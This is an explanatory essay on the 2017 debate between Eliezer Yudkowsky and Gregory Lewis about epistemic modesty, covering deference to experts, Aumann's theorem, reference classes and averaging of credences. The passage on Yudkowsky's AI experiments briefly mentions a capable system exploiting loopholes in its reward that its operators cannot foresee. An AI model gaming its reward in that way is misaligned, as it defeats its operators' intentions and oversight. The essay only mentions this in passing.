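# Yudkowsky and Gregory Lewis on epistemic modesty: when to defer to experts and when to trust your own judgment

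## What the two authors disagree about

Epistemic modesty is the view that people should give heavy weight to the opinions of other competent people, even when their own reading of the evidence points elsewhere. It matters when someone is convinced by an argument that most experts reject. For example, a researcher might spend several months on a problem outside their field, decide that the standard answer is wrong, and find no flaw in their argument after checking it repeatedly. Specialists who have worked on the subject for decades know the argument, or something close to it, and are not convinced. The researcher can trust the argument, or can reason that a large group of better-informed people has probably seen something the researcher missed. Most of us would do some of each, but it is hard to say how much.

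In autumn 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gregory Lewis gave opposing answers to the question of when to defer to experts. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, was then a senior research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems safe. Lewis had trained as a doctor and was working on global catastrophic biological risks, such as severe pandemics. Both wrote for two overlapping audiences: the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on the website LessWrong, and the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. People in these groups often back ideas that established institutions ignore, so the question had practical consequences for them. Yudkowsky's own example is AI alignment, the problem of designing AI systems whose goals remain safe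 as they become more capable. He recalls that almost nobody worked on it before 2015, and that it made sense to ask whether academics' silence meant there was nothing useful to find.

### The order of publication

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October. Yudkowsky answered in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, which he released online in instalments. According to MIRI's *November 2017 Newsletter*, the first two chapters were up by 3 November, with the rest due over the following two weeks. Yudkowsky posted the two chapters that deal most directly with modesty, *Blind Empiricism* (2017) and *Against Modest Epistemology*, on 12 and 14 November. MIRI announced the complete book on 16 November in *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017).

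Lewis's essay preceded both chapters by about a fortnight. Neither chapter mentions him, and Yudkowsky had already named modesty as his opponent in the book's opening chapter, so it would be wrong to read them as a rebuttal. Lewis could not reply to the chapters either, but he anticipates one of their main ideas, that one can predict when a whole body of experts will go wrong. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post from that November, was inspired by Yudkowsky's book and makes points very close to Lewis's, though its writer discovered the overlap only after finishing it.

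The two authors also have different aims, which matters more than the dates. Lewis defends one fairly precise thesis, which he calls strong modesty. He holds that in virtually all cases, you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of any other person who is equally good at judging the question. He recommends following an idealised consensus of the expert class, the people whose opinion on that question deserves the most weight, rather than the majority of mankind.

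Yudkowsky uses "modesty" for what he calls "a fairly diverse set of positions" that rest on similar arguments. One is the majoritarianism of Hal Finney, a software developer who by default preferred the average opinion of humanity to his own judgement. Others are milder habits, such as reminding yourself that you are as likely as not to be below average in talent, or refusing to predict what customers will want because theories get people into trouble. An objection that works against Finney's position may not apply to Lewis's, so a reader has to check which position each argument addresses.

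### Credences, peers and two kinds of outside view

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An *epistemic peer* is someone as likely as you to judge a given question correctly, and an *epistemic superior* is someone more likely to do so. Both depend on the question, so a cardiologist may be your superior on heart failure and your peer on the minimum wage. *Epistemic modesty* uses a stricter basic case, in which the other person is exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you and shares your *prior*, the credences you start from before seeing the evidence. Since nobody meets such a person, people have to estimate who their peers are, and much of the dispute is about how they should do so.

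The *object level* is the evidence and argument about the question itself. For the researcher, this is the data and reasoning they find convincing. The number of specialists who disagree, their training and their track record are instead evidence about who is likely to judge the question well.

Taking the *inside view* means judging a case by modelling its particular causes. Taking the *outside view*, in its original sense, means setting those particulars aside and asking how similar cases have usually turned out. The standard example is planning. Yudkowsky cites research by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross on students who expected to finish their assignments ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, so they would have predicted better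 by relying on their history instead of their plans. The set of cases that someone treats as similar is the *reference class*, and people can disagree about which one to use. Yudkowsky calls it "reference class tennis" when each side insists on its own, and he thinks the only way out is to go back to the causes and ask which similarities matter.

In this debate, however, "outside view" also covers something different, deference to other judges. Lewis opens with an imaginary mother who plans to make easy money by betting against Google's shares. Her family might cite research that found day traders seldom make much, which is a base rate from similar cases. They might instead appeal to what other judges believe, by pointing out that the professionals on the other side of her bet have better information, or that her husband, her parents and her children all think it a terrible idea. Lewis groups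 all of these replies under modesty because in each, the family places her in some population and infers from it how likely she is to be right.

Using base rates is different from deferring to other people. A founder who ignores everybody's advice but expects her company to do about as well as the average firm in its industry is using a base rate without deferring to anyone. If a patient accepts a surgeon's assurance that an operation will go well, despite the operation's poor statistics, he is deferring and ignoring the base rate. Yudkowsky addresses the two roughly separately, in different chapters. *Blind Empiricism* is mainly about people who rely so heavily on base rates that they stop building models at all. *Against Modest Epistemology* begins by turning to people who are happy to use models but wary of trusting their own over someone else's.

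The planning studies are good evidence that people predict their own progress badly, but they provide little evidence about whether someone who has studied a disputed argument should adopt the majority's conclusion. Base rates are still relevant to deference, because one can ask how often people who reject an expert consensus turn out to be right. Much of the dispute is about this use of base rates. Rule M, Yudkowsky's formal reconstruction of modesty, specifies how broad the reference class of judges must be.

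### Aumann's theorem

Part of modesty's appeal comes from a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two ideal Bayesians, who update on evidence exactly as probability theory requires, start from the same prior but may have seen different evidence. If their current credences in a claim are common knowledge (each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely), then those credences must be equal.

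Let Ann and Bob be the two people, and take the smallest set of possible situations that, by their common knowledge, contains the true one. Ann's evidence divides this set into groups of situations that she cannot tell apart. Because her credence in the claim is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, say 0.8. The claim's probability across the whole set is an average over those groups, so it is also 0.8. Bob's evidence divides the set differently, but by the same reasoning his credence also equals the claim's probability across the whole set. Because Ann and Bob share a prior, that probability is the same for both of them, so their credences are equal.

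People who disagree need not settle on the average of their views. Suppose a coin lands on one side two times in three, and Ann and Bob think it equally likely to favour heads or tails. Each tosses it once in private and sees heads, so each has a credence of 2/3 that it favours heads. When they share their credences, each can infer the other's toss. The second head raises the odds from 2:1 to 4:1, a credence of 0.8, so both end up more confident than either was alone. If Bob had seen tails, their credences would have been 2/3 and 1/3, and sharing them would have brought both to 1/2, which is the average. Lewis concedes in a footnote that straight averaging does not quite work as a rule for peers, and offers it as an approximation to a better account still to come.

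In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that Aumann's result holds under weaker assumptions that fit real people better, including some that allow for limited computing power. If two people with the same prior understand each other's positions and still disagree, at least one of them is making a mistake. Cowen and Hanson suspect that such disagreements often persist because each person assumes they reason better than others do.

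Neither Yudkowsky nor Lewis disputes Aumann's mathematics. Lewis cites Aumann only in passing, to support the idea that the right credence on a given body of evidence cannot depend on whose brain has it. He concludes that two peers who have shared everything, like Adam and Beatrice in his main example, should deliberately bring their credences together.

Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from Aumann's theorem. Ideal Bayesians converge because each follows the evidence, which includes the other's opinion, and neither ever departs from their own best estimate in order to agree. A real person who hears that a stranger disagrees does not know that the stranger shares their prior, reasons soundly or has taken in the argument. Yudkowsky thinks something close to Aumann's conditions holds between him and a few people whose judgement he has tested, and he makes an extra effort to agree with them,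 but he does not think it holds between two people picked at random. This seems to be the right reading of the theorem, which doesn't establish who counts as an ideal reasoner. It does not refute Lewis, though, because his case rests mainly on how well different policies would perform on average, and he could drop the footnote without weakening it much.

### The equal weight view and its rival

Philosophers had debated similar questions for about a decade before 2017. On the *equal weight view*, which Adam Elga defended in 2007, someone who learns that a peer disagrees should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own. On the rival *steadfast* view, someone who has in fact reasoned well from the evidence may keep their belief, since an equally able peer may still be the one who made a mistake this time.

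Lewis's strong modesty is the equal weight view applied very widely, with extra weight for epistemic superiors. Yudkowsky also accepts that other people's opinions are evidence, sometimes strong evidence, but he resists any general rule that sets the weight of those opinions before he has looked at who holds them and how those people reached them.

### Where an outsider might know better

Yudkowsky's attack on modesty comes after four chapters of economics and is hard to understand without them. In the preface, he says the book is about a generalised notion of efficient markets. In an efficient market, a smart individual should doubt that they can spot a mispriced asset, and Yudkowsky wants to know where else in society they should feel the same doubt.

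Yudkowsky's model of a system that deserves complete deference is the short-term pricing of heavily traded shares relative to one another. Firms pay people with physics doctorates highly to find errors in these prices, and pay them more if they succeed. The traders learn quickly whether they were right. Anyone who finds an error can trade on it without a committee's permission, and the trade pushes the price towards its correct value. An outsider who thinks they have seen what all these people missed has almost certainly made a mistake. He compares this to noticing a $20 bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station, where somebody would have picked it up if it were real.

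Without that mechanism, errors can last. House prices in a city may be plainly too high, but nobody can sell a house short, so people who see the error can't profit from it and their knowledge doesn't bring prices down. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable but not efficient. He calls a system *adequate* if it at least makes the large, easily found improvements in whatever we care about, such as using a known way to save thousands of lives for a few dollars each. A system is *inadequate* if its incentives lead people to leave such improvements unmade.

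In the chapter *Moloch's Toolbox*, Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. Sometimes the people who make a decision do not gain from making it well. His leading example is the governors of the Bank of Japan, who receive no bonus when the Japanese economy grows, and no outsider can overrule them and collect a reward for being right. Sometimes the people who know what is wrong cannot convince the people with the power to change it, which economists call asymmetric information. Sometimes everyone is caught in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone. For example, a scientist who gives up quick, publishable projects for a long, risky one will lose ground to colleagues who do not, even if they would all prefer a field that rewarded long, risky work.

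On this account, an outsider can know better than an institution without being cleverer than anyone inside it, because the institution as a whole may act less intelligently than its members. Yudkowsky complains that modest people tend to hear such claims as boasts about rank. But an outsider who sees an error often can't correct it, because the incentives that keep it in place also block newcomers. For example, a charity that finds a far more cost-effective way to help people may still struggle to raise money. Yudkowsky usually claims only to have picked the right side in an existing dispute between experts, not to have worked out the better answer himself. He thinks this is far easier, just as guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race is easier than winning it. He also warns that people who find inadequacy wherever they look are no longer learning anything from looking.

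Yudkowsky's alternative to modesty seems mild. He says it is "okay to reason about the particulars of where civilization might be inadequate", to act on the result, and to change one's mind when observation contradicts it. He does not say that everybody can beat their civilisation all the time. Lewis grants that institutions fail through bad incentives. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how often they fail badly enough for an outsider to notice, and about whether an outsider's belief that he has found such a failure deserves more trust than the expert opinion it would replace.

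## Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Spotting an institution's failure requires some model of how it works, so Yudkowsky starts by defending the use of models. In *Blind Empiricism*, he admits that some evidence supports people who prefer base rates to theories. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts who rely on one simple, overarching theory forecast worse than those who draw on many smaller observations.

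Research on planning points to the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Planning Fallacy* describes an experiment in which psychologists asked one group to describe where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked only when they expected to finish, said four days before on average. Both groups finished about three days before. This mainly shows that detailed planning makes people optimistic. The study of Japanese students' essay assignments is better evidence for the outside view, because the students' past record was an accurate forecast.

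In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross also found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not how long other people's will. This slightly favours deference, since a friend who has never seen your plan may predict your finishing date better than you can.

### Three conversations about models

Yudkowsky accepts all of this as advice about planning, but he complains that people apply it far too widely. He illustrates this with three conversations, and warns that his versions are unfair to the people he spoke to.

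One was about writing code to test ideas in AI. Yudkowsky wanted to see each experiment before he learned its result so that he could practice predicting outcomes, because he thinks that with smarter-than-human AI, a result nobody foresaw could be fatal. He also worried that people would treat results he could have predicted as evidence against him. For example, he expects that making a fairly weak system smarter will often make it more helpful, and that serious trouble starts once the system can find loopholes in its reward that its operators cannot foresee. Someone who remembers this as "smarter systems are always less aligned" will think a smarter, more helpful system refutes him.

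A MIRI supporter with a strong technical background objected to his request. Yudkowsky came to suspect that the supporter thought "making a prediction" meant predicting the result instead of running the experiment. In Yudkowsky's view, an experiment can count against a theory only if the theory's advocates have said beforehand what they expect. He grants that this works only for people who can drop a theory when its prediction fails, and that most people can't.

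In another conversation, a startup founder wanted to show users a primitive version of a web application as soon as possible to see whether they liked it. Yudkowsky predicted that they would not. Startup guides recommend launching a "minimum viable product", which he defines as the smallest product that is the best available tool for some task, and this one was not the best tool for anything. The users rejected it. The founder was disheartened, but Yudkowsky thought the founder had learned very little from the rejection without a hypothesis about what the users were trying to do. His correct prediction only weakly supports his approach, since anyone who knew that most early products fail would have predicted the same.

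The last conversation was with a member of the effective altruism community who had founded a company that made a physical product, which Yudkowsky disguises as "Snowshoes". The founder did not expect the company to outgrow the average firm in a related industry, "Flippers". Yudkowsky pointed out that customers used the two products quite differently and asked how many of the Snowshoes already in use would be worth replacing with the improved version, which struck the founder as fantasy.

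They had the same disagreement about prices. Flippers came in a Basic version and a preassembled Deluxe version, which sold for much more even though assembly was easy. The founder thought that a Deluxe version of his own product would cost too much to ship, and that a Basic version would not earn enough at the usual prices. Yudkowsky suggested that price-sensitive customers might all be buying Basic Flippers, so that only people who did not care about price bought Deluxe. If so, the founder could not infer much from the price gap about what Snowshoes customers would pay, since most of them did not buy Flippers. The founder replied that such explanations are very easy to make up. Yudkowsky agreed, but thinks that people can learn to reject bad ones, and that founders who never try will succeed only by luck.

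He does not report how either company did, so the conversations illustrate his view but do not test it. His point in the Snowshoes case is still fair, because an accurate base rate from the wrong industry can badly mislead a founder.

Yudkowsky concludes that the outside view works better than the inside view when the cases share their causes and people tend to be too optimistic about them, as with one person's successive Christmas shopping trips. It fails when a new case works differently from its apparent precedents, or when each side picks its own reference class. The Snowshoes founder could compare his company with the average Flippers firm or with firms that had few direct competitors. He could not choose between these comparisons by counting companies, so he would have to think about why customers buy the product.

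Yudkowsky gives two examples of what good models can do: the first moon rocket, whose path engineers plotted before launch, and computer chips, which engineers can check before anyone manufactures them. But both depend on physics that people had already tested thoroughly. A founder's theory of his customers has no such backing, and he can't judge from these examples how far to trust it.

### Deferring to particular people

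In *Against Modest Epistemology*, Yudkowsky asks how he would design a brain that he knew would have flaws. It would spend most of its time on object-level questions, such as Japan's interest rates. It would spend less time estimating how reliable it and various authorities were, and would correct those estimates as it saw who turned out to be right. It would look for its own failings as even-handedly as for other people's, but need not conclude that each side was equally likely to be wrong. It would rarely ask whether someone else was better at judging reliability, and would want strong evidence about that particular person before deferring.

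Yudkowsky got such evidence about Anna Salamon, a colleague who later headed the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. They disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, which are time or money already spent that can't be recovered. He wanted to write a careful script for the leaders of local LessWrong meetups. She wanted to find some volunteers, improvise a session and see what happened. He expected an improvised session to fail and thought they would learn little from one more failed attempt to correct a bias. The script took about two months, and it failed miserably when an experienced meetup leader tried it.

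Yudkowsky already knew that Salamon was often right, but he was surprised that she had heard his reasons, still disagreed, and turned out to be right even though his usual ways of judging who was thinking more clearly had favoured him. Since then he has been reluctant to disagree with her once she has heard him out. He treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly, whom he had once confidently and wrongly thought should leave academia. Yudkowsky still doubts that "oracle" AI, which only answers questions, is a useful idea to study, but he reconsiders it now and then because Bostrom thinks it might be.

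In Yudkowsky's view, the usual rules of modesty would not have helped him with Salamon. Only the two of them had considered the question, so there was no majority to follow, and neither belonged to an academic mainstream. He also had the more impressive record of teaching rationality, so a rule of trusting track records would have favoured him. He is right about these rules, but the equal weight view would have moved him halfway towards Salamon if he had recognised her as a peer. Lewis might also have advised them both to consult a professional lesson designer. Still, Yudkowsky learned that Salamon was his peer only when the script failed, so he could not have applied the equal weight view before then.

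The episode is also in tension with his advice to the founder of the web application. Yudkowsky now says that if you can improvise something and test it immediately, you always should, even if you expect it to fail, because you don't know what you will learn. The founder could have said much the same. The two pieces of advice are compatible if you write down what you expect to happen before you run the quick test.

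### The crackpot objection

Yudkowsky once pressed someone for a formal version of modesty. The person suggested that each of us has a black box, our brain, which produces opinions. We all received our boxes at random, so nobody can begin by assuming that their own is better than average. Yudkowsky replies that he did not start from that assumption. He learned Bayes's rule, which specifies how to revise a credence in light of evidence, noticed when other people broke it, and practised techniques such as abandoning sunk costs. He therefore expects to do somewhat better than people who have made no such effort. Defenders of modesty respond that any crackpot could say the same.

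Yudkowsky answers with Flon's Law, a saying among programmers that no language will ever make it even slightly difficult to write bad code. Designing a language to stop bad programmers is therefore pointless. He thinks it is equally pointless to design a way of thinking to stop crackpots, who can misuse any advice and will ignore advice to be modest.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because some programming languages automatically catch certain kinds of mistake, which helps careful programmers. Similarly, a habit of deference might help sensible people who are wrong without knowing it, even if it does nothing for crackpots. Flon's Law is also no answer to a better form of the objection, which is that people's descriptions of themselves are poor evidence that they reason well if people who reason badly describe themselves the same way.

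Yudkowsky has a stronger reply from probability theory. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that a good reasoner must use all the available evidence, whichever conclusion it supports. So if you know Bayes's rule, you should estimate your accuracy as P(accurate | knows Bayes's rule), the probability that you are accurate given that you know the rule, rather than as P(accurate), which leaves out something you know. Yudkowsky thinks that modesty requires this kind of omission. A modest reasoner must replace "I have practised debiasing exercises, and experience suggests they helped" with "I use methods that I think are good", and then expect the average performance of everybody who could say the same.

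Yudkowsky says he would take modesty very seriously if it had a sensible formal basis and he saw modest people outperforming him and others. He suspects that its appeal comes partly from anxious underconfidence and from status regulation, the urge to slap down people who claim more standing than they have, but he leaves that explanation for the next chapter.

### Rule M and three absurd conclusions

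Yudkowsky wrote Rule M to capture the reasoning behind the crackpot objection. Let X be a very general description that covers the specific beliefs X1, X2, X3 and so on. If X is "I have an above-average way of forming beliefs", then X1 could be faith in the Bible, X2 faith in the words of Muhammad, and X3 belief in Bayes's rule. Suppose the people who hold any of these beliefs have an average fallibility of F, and most of them think their own belief is unlike the others and that they are less fallible than average. Under Rule M, you must then estimate your own fallibility as F, based only on your membership in X. You may not consider your membership in X3 or the average fallibility of people in X3.

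Yudkowsky draws three absurd conclusions from this way of thinking. He asked the person with the black-box theory why they did not believe in God, since most people's boxes produce that belief. "Just no," the person said. Yudkowsky asked why he could not say "just no" to interpretations of quantum mechanics that he rejects. Replying that no particular god has majority support does not help, because no exact version of modern physics has it either.

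He then imagines the first superintelligent AI. Every earlier agent that believed itself far more intelligent than any human was wrong, and many were psychiatric patients. The AI remembers that engineers built it, but a patient may remember being chosen by God, and both will insist that their case is different. Under Rule M, the AI may not use these details, so it should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient.

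The last case concerns dreams. People who are dreaming usually do not realize it. Yudkowsky supposes that one-third of the moments in which people believe they are awake occur in dreams. Under Rule M, you should therefore think there is about a one-in-three chance that you are asleep as you read this.

Bayes's rule gives a different answer. Let E be some feature of experience that is common in waking life and rare in dreams, such as a page of text that stays the same when you look back at it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that E is present in 99% of waking moments and 5% of dreaming ones. Then:

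P(awake | E) = (2/3 × 0.99) / (2/3 × 0.99 + 1/3 × 0.05) = 0.660 / 0.677 ≈ 0.975

With E, the chance that you are asleep falls from one in three to about one in forty. Someone whose dreams are unusually realistic should use a higher figure than 5%, but even at 50%, the chance of being asleep is only about one in five. A waking person shouldn't ignore E just because most dreamers will never do this calculation. Yudkowsky similarly says that he can use Bayesian inference to learn that he isn't a rock, even though a rock can't use it to learn that it is one.

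### How far the argument reaches Lewis

Rule M is a bad rule, but Lewis doesn't endorse it. He allows people to consider specific facts about themselves. He would count being a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) as a reason to treat a person as an epistemic superior. He thinks he may be the world's leading expert on how much ill health a doctor prevents over a career, because hardly anyone else has looked into it. He comes closest to Rule M when he observes that most crackpots can explain why the mainstream rejects them, so having such an explanation may not distinguish you from them. But he treats this as a reason for suspicion that good enough evidence could overcome, whereas Rule M would forbid you from considering that evidence at all.

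The argument about God works against anyone who gives every person's opinion equal weight. Lewis, however, weights people by expertise and by how independently they formed their views, and his credence in theism is 0.1. He largely discounts the popularity of religion because believers did not reach their views independently. He also discounts the theism of most philosophers of religion because the field probably attracts believers. More intelligent and better-informed people tend to be atheists, but some very good reasoners are religious, so he does not go much closer to zero.

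Yudkowsky objects to this sort of weighting because choosing whom to weight already relies on your own judgement. If you may defer only to members of the US National Academy of Sciences, most of whom do not believe in God, then theists may defer only to their favourite priesthood. Lewis concedes much of this. He agrees that there is no pure outside view, since everyone needs some initial beliefs about who is reliable, and that working out who formed their beliefs independently comes close to assessing the reasons for those beliefs. His 0.1 depends on such choices, and someone who thought religious experience a good source of knowledge would choose differently.

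Even so, you may be much better at choosing experts than at answering their questions. A patient can often tell a good hospital from a bad one without being able to read a scan. The rejoinder is strongest where choosing the experts is hardest to separate from answering the question, as with questions about God, and weakest where experts have a record that outsiders can check.

### Evidence about your own skill

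The dream calculation works because E is rare in dreams and because a waking person can tell that it is present. If your only evidence were a feeling that everything around you is coherent, and people had this feeling in 99% of waking moments and 90% of dreaming ones, the probability that you are awake would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69. To use Yudkowsky's argument against experts, you need evidence about your own reasoning that is rare when people reason badly and that you can recognize when you reason well.

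Feeling confident in your own skill is often weak evidence that you have it. The philosopher David Christensen discusses a standard example in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026), a defence of modesty. Someone does a calculation in a sealed chamber, is confident of the answer, and then learns that the chamber has too little oxygen for clear thinking. People short of oxygen make many mistakes while feeling clear-headed, so feeling clear-headed should not reassure this person much. Christensen's more ordinary example is a teacher who has never noticed any bias in his own marking. If he learns that men like him tend to mark the same paper differently depending on the name at the top, he should become less confident in his marks unless he marks anonymously. Christensen's principle, that your confidence should reflect the evidence of your own fallibility, is compatible with Yudkowsky's demand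 to use all the evidence. In both examples, the person should give the most weight to evidence other than their own impression of how well they are thinking.

Yudkowsky's superintelligence has evidence of that kind because, unlike a psychiatric patient, it could solve problems that no human can solve. A person who disagrees with experts can look for similar evidence in their own past predictions. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one in ten people who reject some expert consensus is right, and that half of those who are right have a strong record of predictions on related questions, compared with one in twenty of those who are wrong. A dissenter with such a record then has about a 53% chance of being right, up from 10%.

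Yudkowsky recommends something close to this. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the last chapter of his book, he tells readers to bet on every question whose answer they can find out, to guard against both overconfidence and underconfidence. He admits that he has no good, repeatable exercises for learning to judge when institutions fail. Betting helps least with questions that stay open for decades, such as how to interpret quantum mechanics, where people may have little to go on besides their own impression of how well they reason.

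In a comment on the same chapter, a reader points out another gap. Yudkowsky explains why society might leave a good idea untried, which bears on P(untried | good). Someone with an untried idea needs to know P(good | untried), which also depends on what share of the ideas that look good really are good. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate that share. If it is very small, people who test such ideas will usually lose their time and money, even in a society that has overlooked many good ones.

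## Lewis's case for strong modesty

If few of the ideas that look good really are good, people need some way to discount how convincing their own ideas seem. Lewis does this by giving his own judgment no more weight than that of any peer.

Lewis's strong modesty combines two claims. Modesty in theory is the claim that facts about who believes what should affect your credence. Modesty in practice is the claim that you should use those facts when you form a view. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, for example because they think people are so bad at choosing experts that they would do better to work the question out themselves. Lewis defends a strong version of both claims and thinks most of the dispute is about practice.

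Hardly anyone rejects the weakest version of modesty. If you think the bins go out on Thursday and all your neighbours have put theirs out on Tuesday, you should at least wonder whether you have the day wrong. Lewis goes much further. For everyday use, he suggests finding the people best placed to answer a question and believing whatever they agree on. If they disagree, he thinks you should have little confidence in any answer, however good one side's arguments seem to you.

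### Adam, Beatrice and Oliver

Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, and they are looking at one that may be an oak. They argue until each knows everything the other thinks relevant. Adam's credence that it is an oak is still 0.8, and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows both credences and that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either of them, so Lewis says he should average their credences to get 0.6.

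To see why, suppose the evidence supports either 0.8 or 0.4, and Oliver thinks these equally likely. If he sides with Adam, his squared error is either 0 or 0.16, which averages 0.08. If he chooses the midpoint, 0.6, it is 0.04 either way. The midpoint has the lower average because squaring penalises large errors heavily. If Oliver cared only about his distance from the right answer, not the squared distance, any credence from 0.4 to 0.8 would do equally well.

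Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows. Adam finds the leaf shapes decisive and Beatrice doesn't, but she is as likely as he is to be right about them. So they too should move to 0.6. A defender of the steadfast view will say that one of them may have read the evidence correctly and should keep their original estimate. Lewis replies that if Adam is biased and nobody knows it, Beatrice would do best to ignore him, but only by luck, since she can't tell which of them is biased.

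Lewis adds that Oliver could make money from their disagreement. He could pay Beatrice 45 cents for a promise of $1 if the tree is an oak, and sell Adam the same promise for 75 cents. Each would like the price, and Oliver would keep 30 cents whatever the tree was. This is a weaker argument for the midpoint, because Adam and Beatrice could prevent the loss by agreeing on any credence. The case for 0.6 in particular depends on their being equally reliable.

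Lewis argues that Adam can do better by moving to 0.6 without setting aside what he knows about leaves. A credence summarizes someone's reasons, so the leaf shapes are already included in Adam's 0.8, and his 0.8 is already included in the 0.6. If he moves to 0.6, still finds the leaves as striking as ever, and compromises between 0.6 and his original 0.8, he ends up at 0.7, which is what he would get by giving his own opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's.

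### Averaging and its limits

Lewis expects larger groups to do better still. He compares brains to cheap thermometers, which become more useful if you take several readings and average them. When people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average usually beats nearly all the individual guesses. Suppose the guesses scatter around the true number with a standard deviation of σ, which is roughly the error to expect from one person. The expected error of the average of n guesses is then:

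σ / √n

Ten people cut the error to about a third, and a hundred people cut it to a tenth.

The formula assumes that people err independently. Experts often don't, because they read the same textbooks, use the same data and listen to one another. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the expected error of the average is:

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average of a hundred judges has an error of σ × √(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25), or about 0.51σ. This is about half the error of a single judge, whereas a hundred independent judges would cut it tenfold. Adding more judges could never bring the error below 0.5σ. The hundred correlated judges are about as accurate as four independent ones.

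This does little to help a lone dissenter, whose own expected error is still at least σ, but it does affect how much a dissenter can contribute. Suppose you add one more judge who is as accurate as each of the hundred but whose errors are unrelated to theirs. To minimise the error, you would give that person about a fifth of the total weight, rather than the 1/101 they would get under equal weighting. Lewis can accept this, since he discounts opinions that people did not form independently. But few outsiders are as accurate as a typical expert, and the extra weight would go to anyone that accurate and independent, not to you in particular.

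Averaging is sometimes the wrong rule. Lewis borrows an example from the majoritarian Hal Finney. Somebody tosses two coins out of sight, tells you how the first one landed, and tells another person how the second one landed. Both coins land heads. You each report a probability of 1/2 that both are heads, so the average is also 1/2. But once you hear each other's reports, you can each be certain that both are heads, because anyone who had heard "tails" would have reported zero.

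Lewis offered averaging only as an approximation and concedes the point, but he calls such cases degenerate. They may be more common than he implies. He recommends the midpoint even if Adam and Beatrice never talk and only hear each other's credences. But if both started at 0.5 and then studied independent evidence, they should multiply their odds. Adam's 4:1 and Beatrice's 2:3 give 8:3, a credence of about 0.73. The midpoint is easiest to defend when people have already shared their evidence and disagree only about how strong it is.

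*More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) discusses another gap, which Jehle and Fitelson pointed out in 2009. Suppose Adam thinks the tree could be an oak, a beech or an ash, and he regards Beatrice as his peer on oaks but not on telling beeches from ashes. If he lowers his credence in oak from 0.8 to 0.6, his credences no longer add up to 1, and averaging does not determine where the missing 0.2 should go. The rule therefore needs an addition, which could be that he changes his other credences as little as possible.

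Lewis uses averaging only as a way to find what an ideal observer would believe. He imagines a population of perfect reasoners who all agree on some question. They then lose some of their abilities and information, each to a different degree, and forget what they believed. If they are now about equally impaired, their best guess at the old answer is the middle of their new opinions. If the less impaired people tend to have higher credences, they should extrapolate that trend to a higher credence still. This is why Lewis speaks of an *idealised* consensus. It also explains why he would sometimes defer completely, since your own opinion can add almost nothing to a far more reliable one, just as a sundial adds almost nothing to an atomic clock.

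### "How are you better?"

People who reject a consensus usually think they have earned the right to. Someone might say that economists disagree about macroeconomics, but that months of careful study have convinced them that one school is right. Lewis argues that this should barely change an outsider's view, because the outsider sees a person with a few months of reading take a side on a question that still divides economists with decades of experience. By symmetry, it should barely change the view of the person who did the reading.

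Others think they have a decisive argument, which the experts may already know. Someone who has taken an introductory economics course may think a minimum wage obviously hurts low-paid workers, because firms will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. Lewis cites a poll of 38 economists who were fairly evenly split on whether it would reduce low-skilled employment, and who leaned towards supporting it overall. They all know the introductory argument, so they probably know something else that is relevant to the question.

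A more sophisticated dissenter explains why the experts are unreliable. Lewis responds by asking "How are you better?", and he thinks most such explanations fail this test. Economists may predict poorly and let ideology distort their views, but the critic may predict no better, and ideology distorts amateurs' views too. Even a bias that affects only the experts may leave them more reliable than the critic. Drug companies, for example, want favourable results whether or not a drug works, but those results are easier to get if it does. And even if a critic shows that academic philosophers are hopeless on consciousness, there are intelligent people outside universities who have thought about it for years. If they don't share the critic's view either, the critic can defer to them instead.

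Lewis uses the debate over free will to show that a successful criticism of some experts may achieve little. Philosophers who believe in God are much more likely to think that free will is incompatible with determinism. Someone who is confident that God does not exist could reasonably discount their opinions. The remaining philosophers would lean further towards compatibilism but would still be far from unanimous, so the critic would not be justified in being very confident of it.

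Yudkowsky's account of inadequacy is one possible answer to Lewis's question, but the test still applies to the outsider's own position. Even if officials have no incentive to find the right answer, that alone is no reason to think a critic has found it.

Someone with new data or a new argument has a better case for disagreeing with the experts, because they have not yet had a chance to respond to it. Lewis suggests forecasting how far it would change their minds, then lowering that estimate because people tend to overrate their own discoveries. The real test of the evidence's strength is to publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. If they hardly move, the person who found it should think less of it and be more cautious about their next discovery.

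Experts may never read a dissenter's argument. Lewis mentions a remedy that Pablo Stafforini suggested, in which the dissenter and a sceptic hire an expert to study it. If the expert moves substantially towards the dissenter's view, the sceptic pays the fee, and otherwise the dissenter does. This helps if experts have overlooked the argument, but not if the whole field shares a blind spot. Lewis thinks it is suspiciously self-serving to blame a blind spot after failing to persuade experts. He is probably right about most people who do this, but testing arguments on experts can't identify the exceptions.

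### Does modesty defeat itself?

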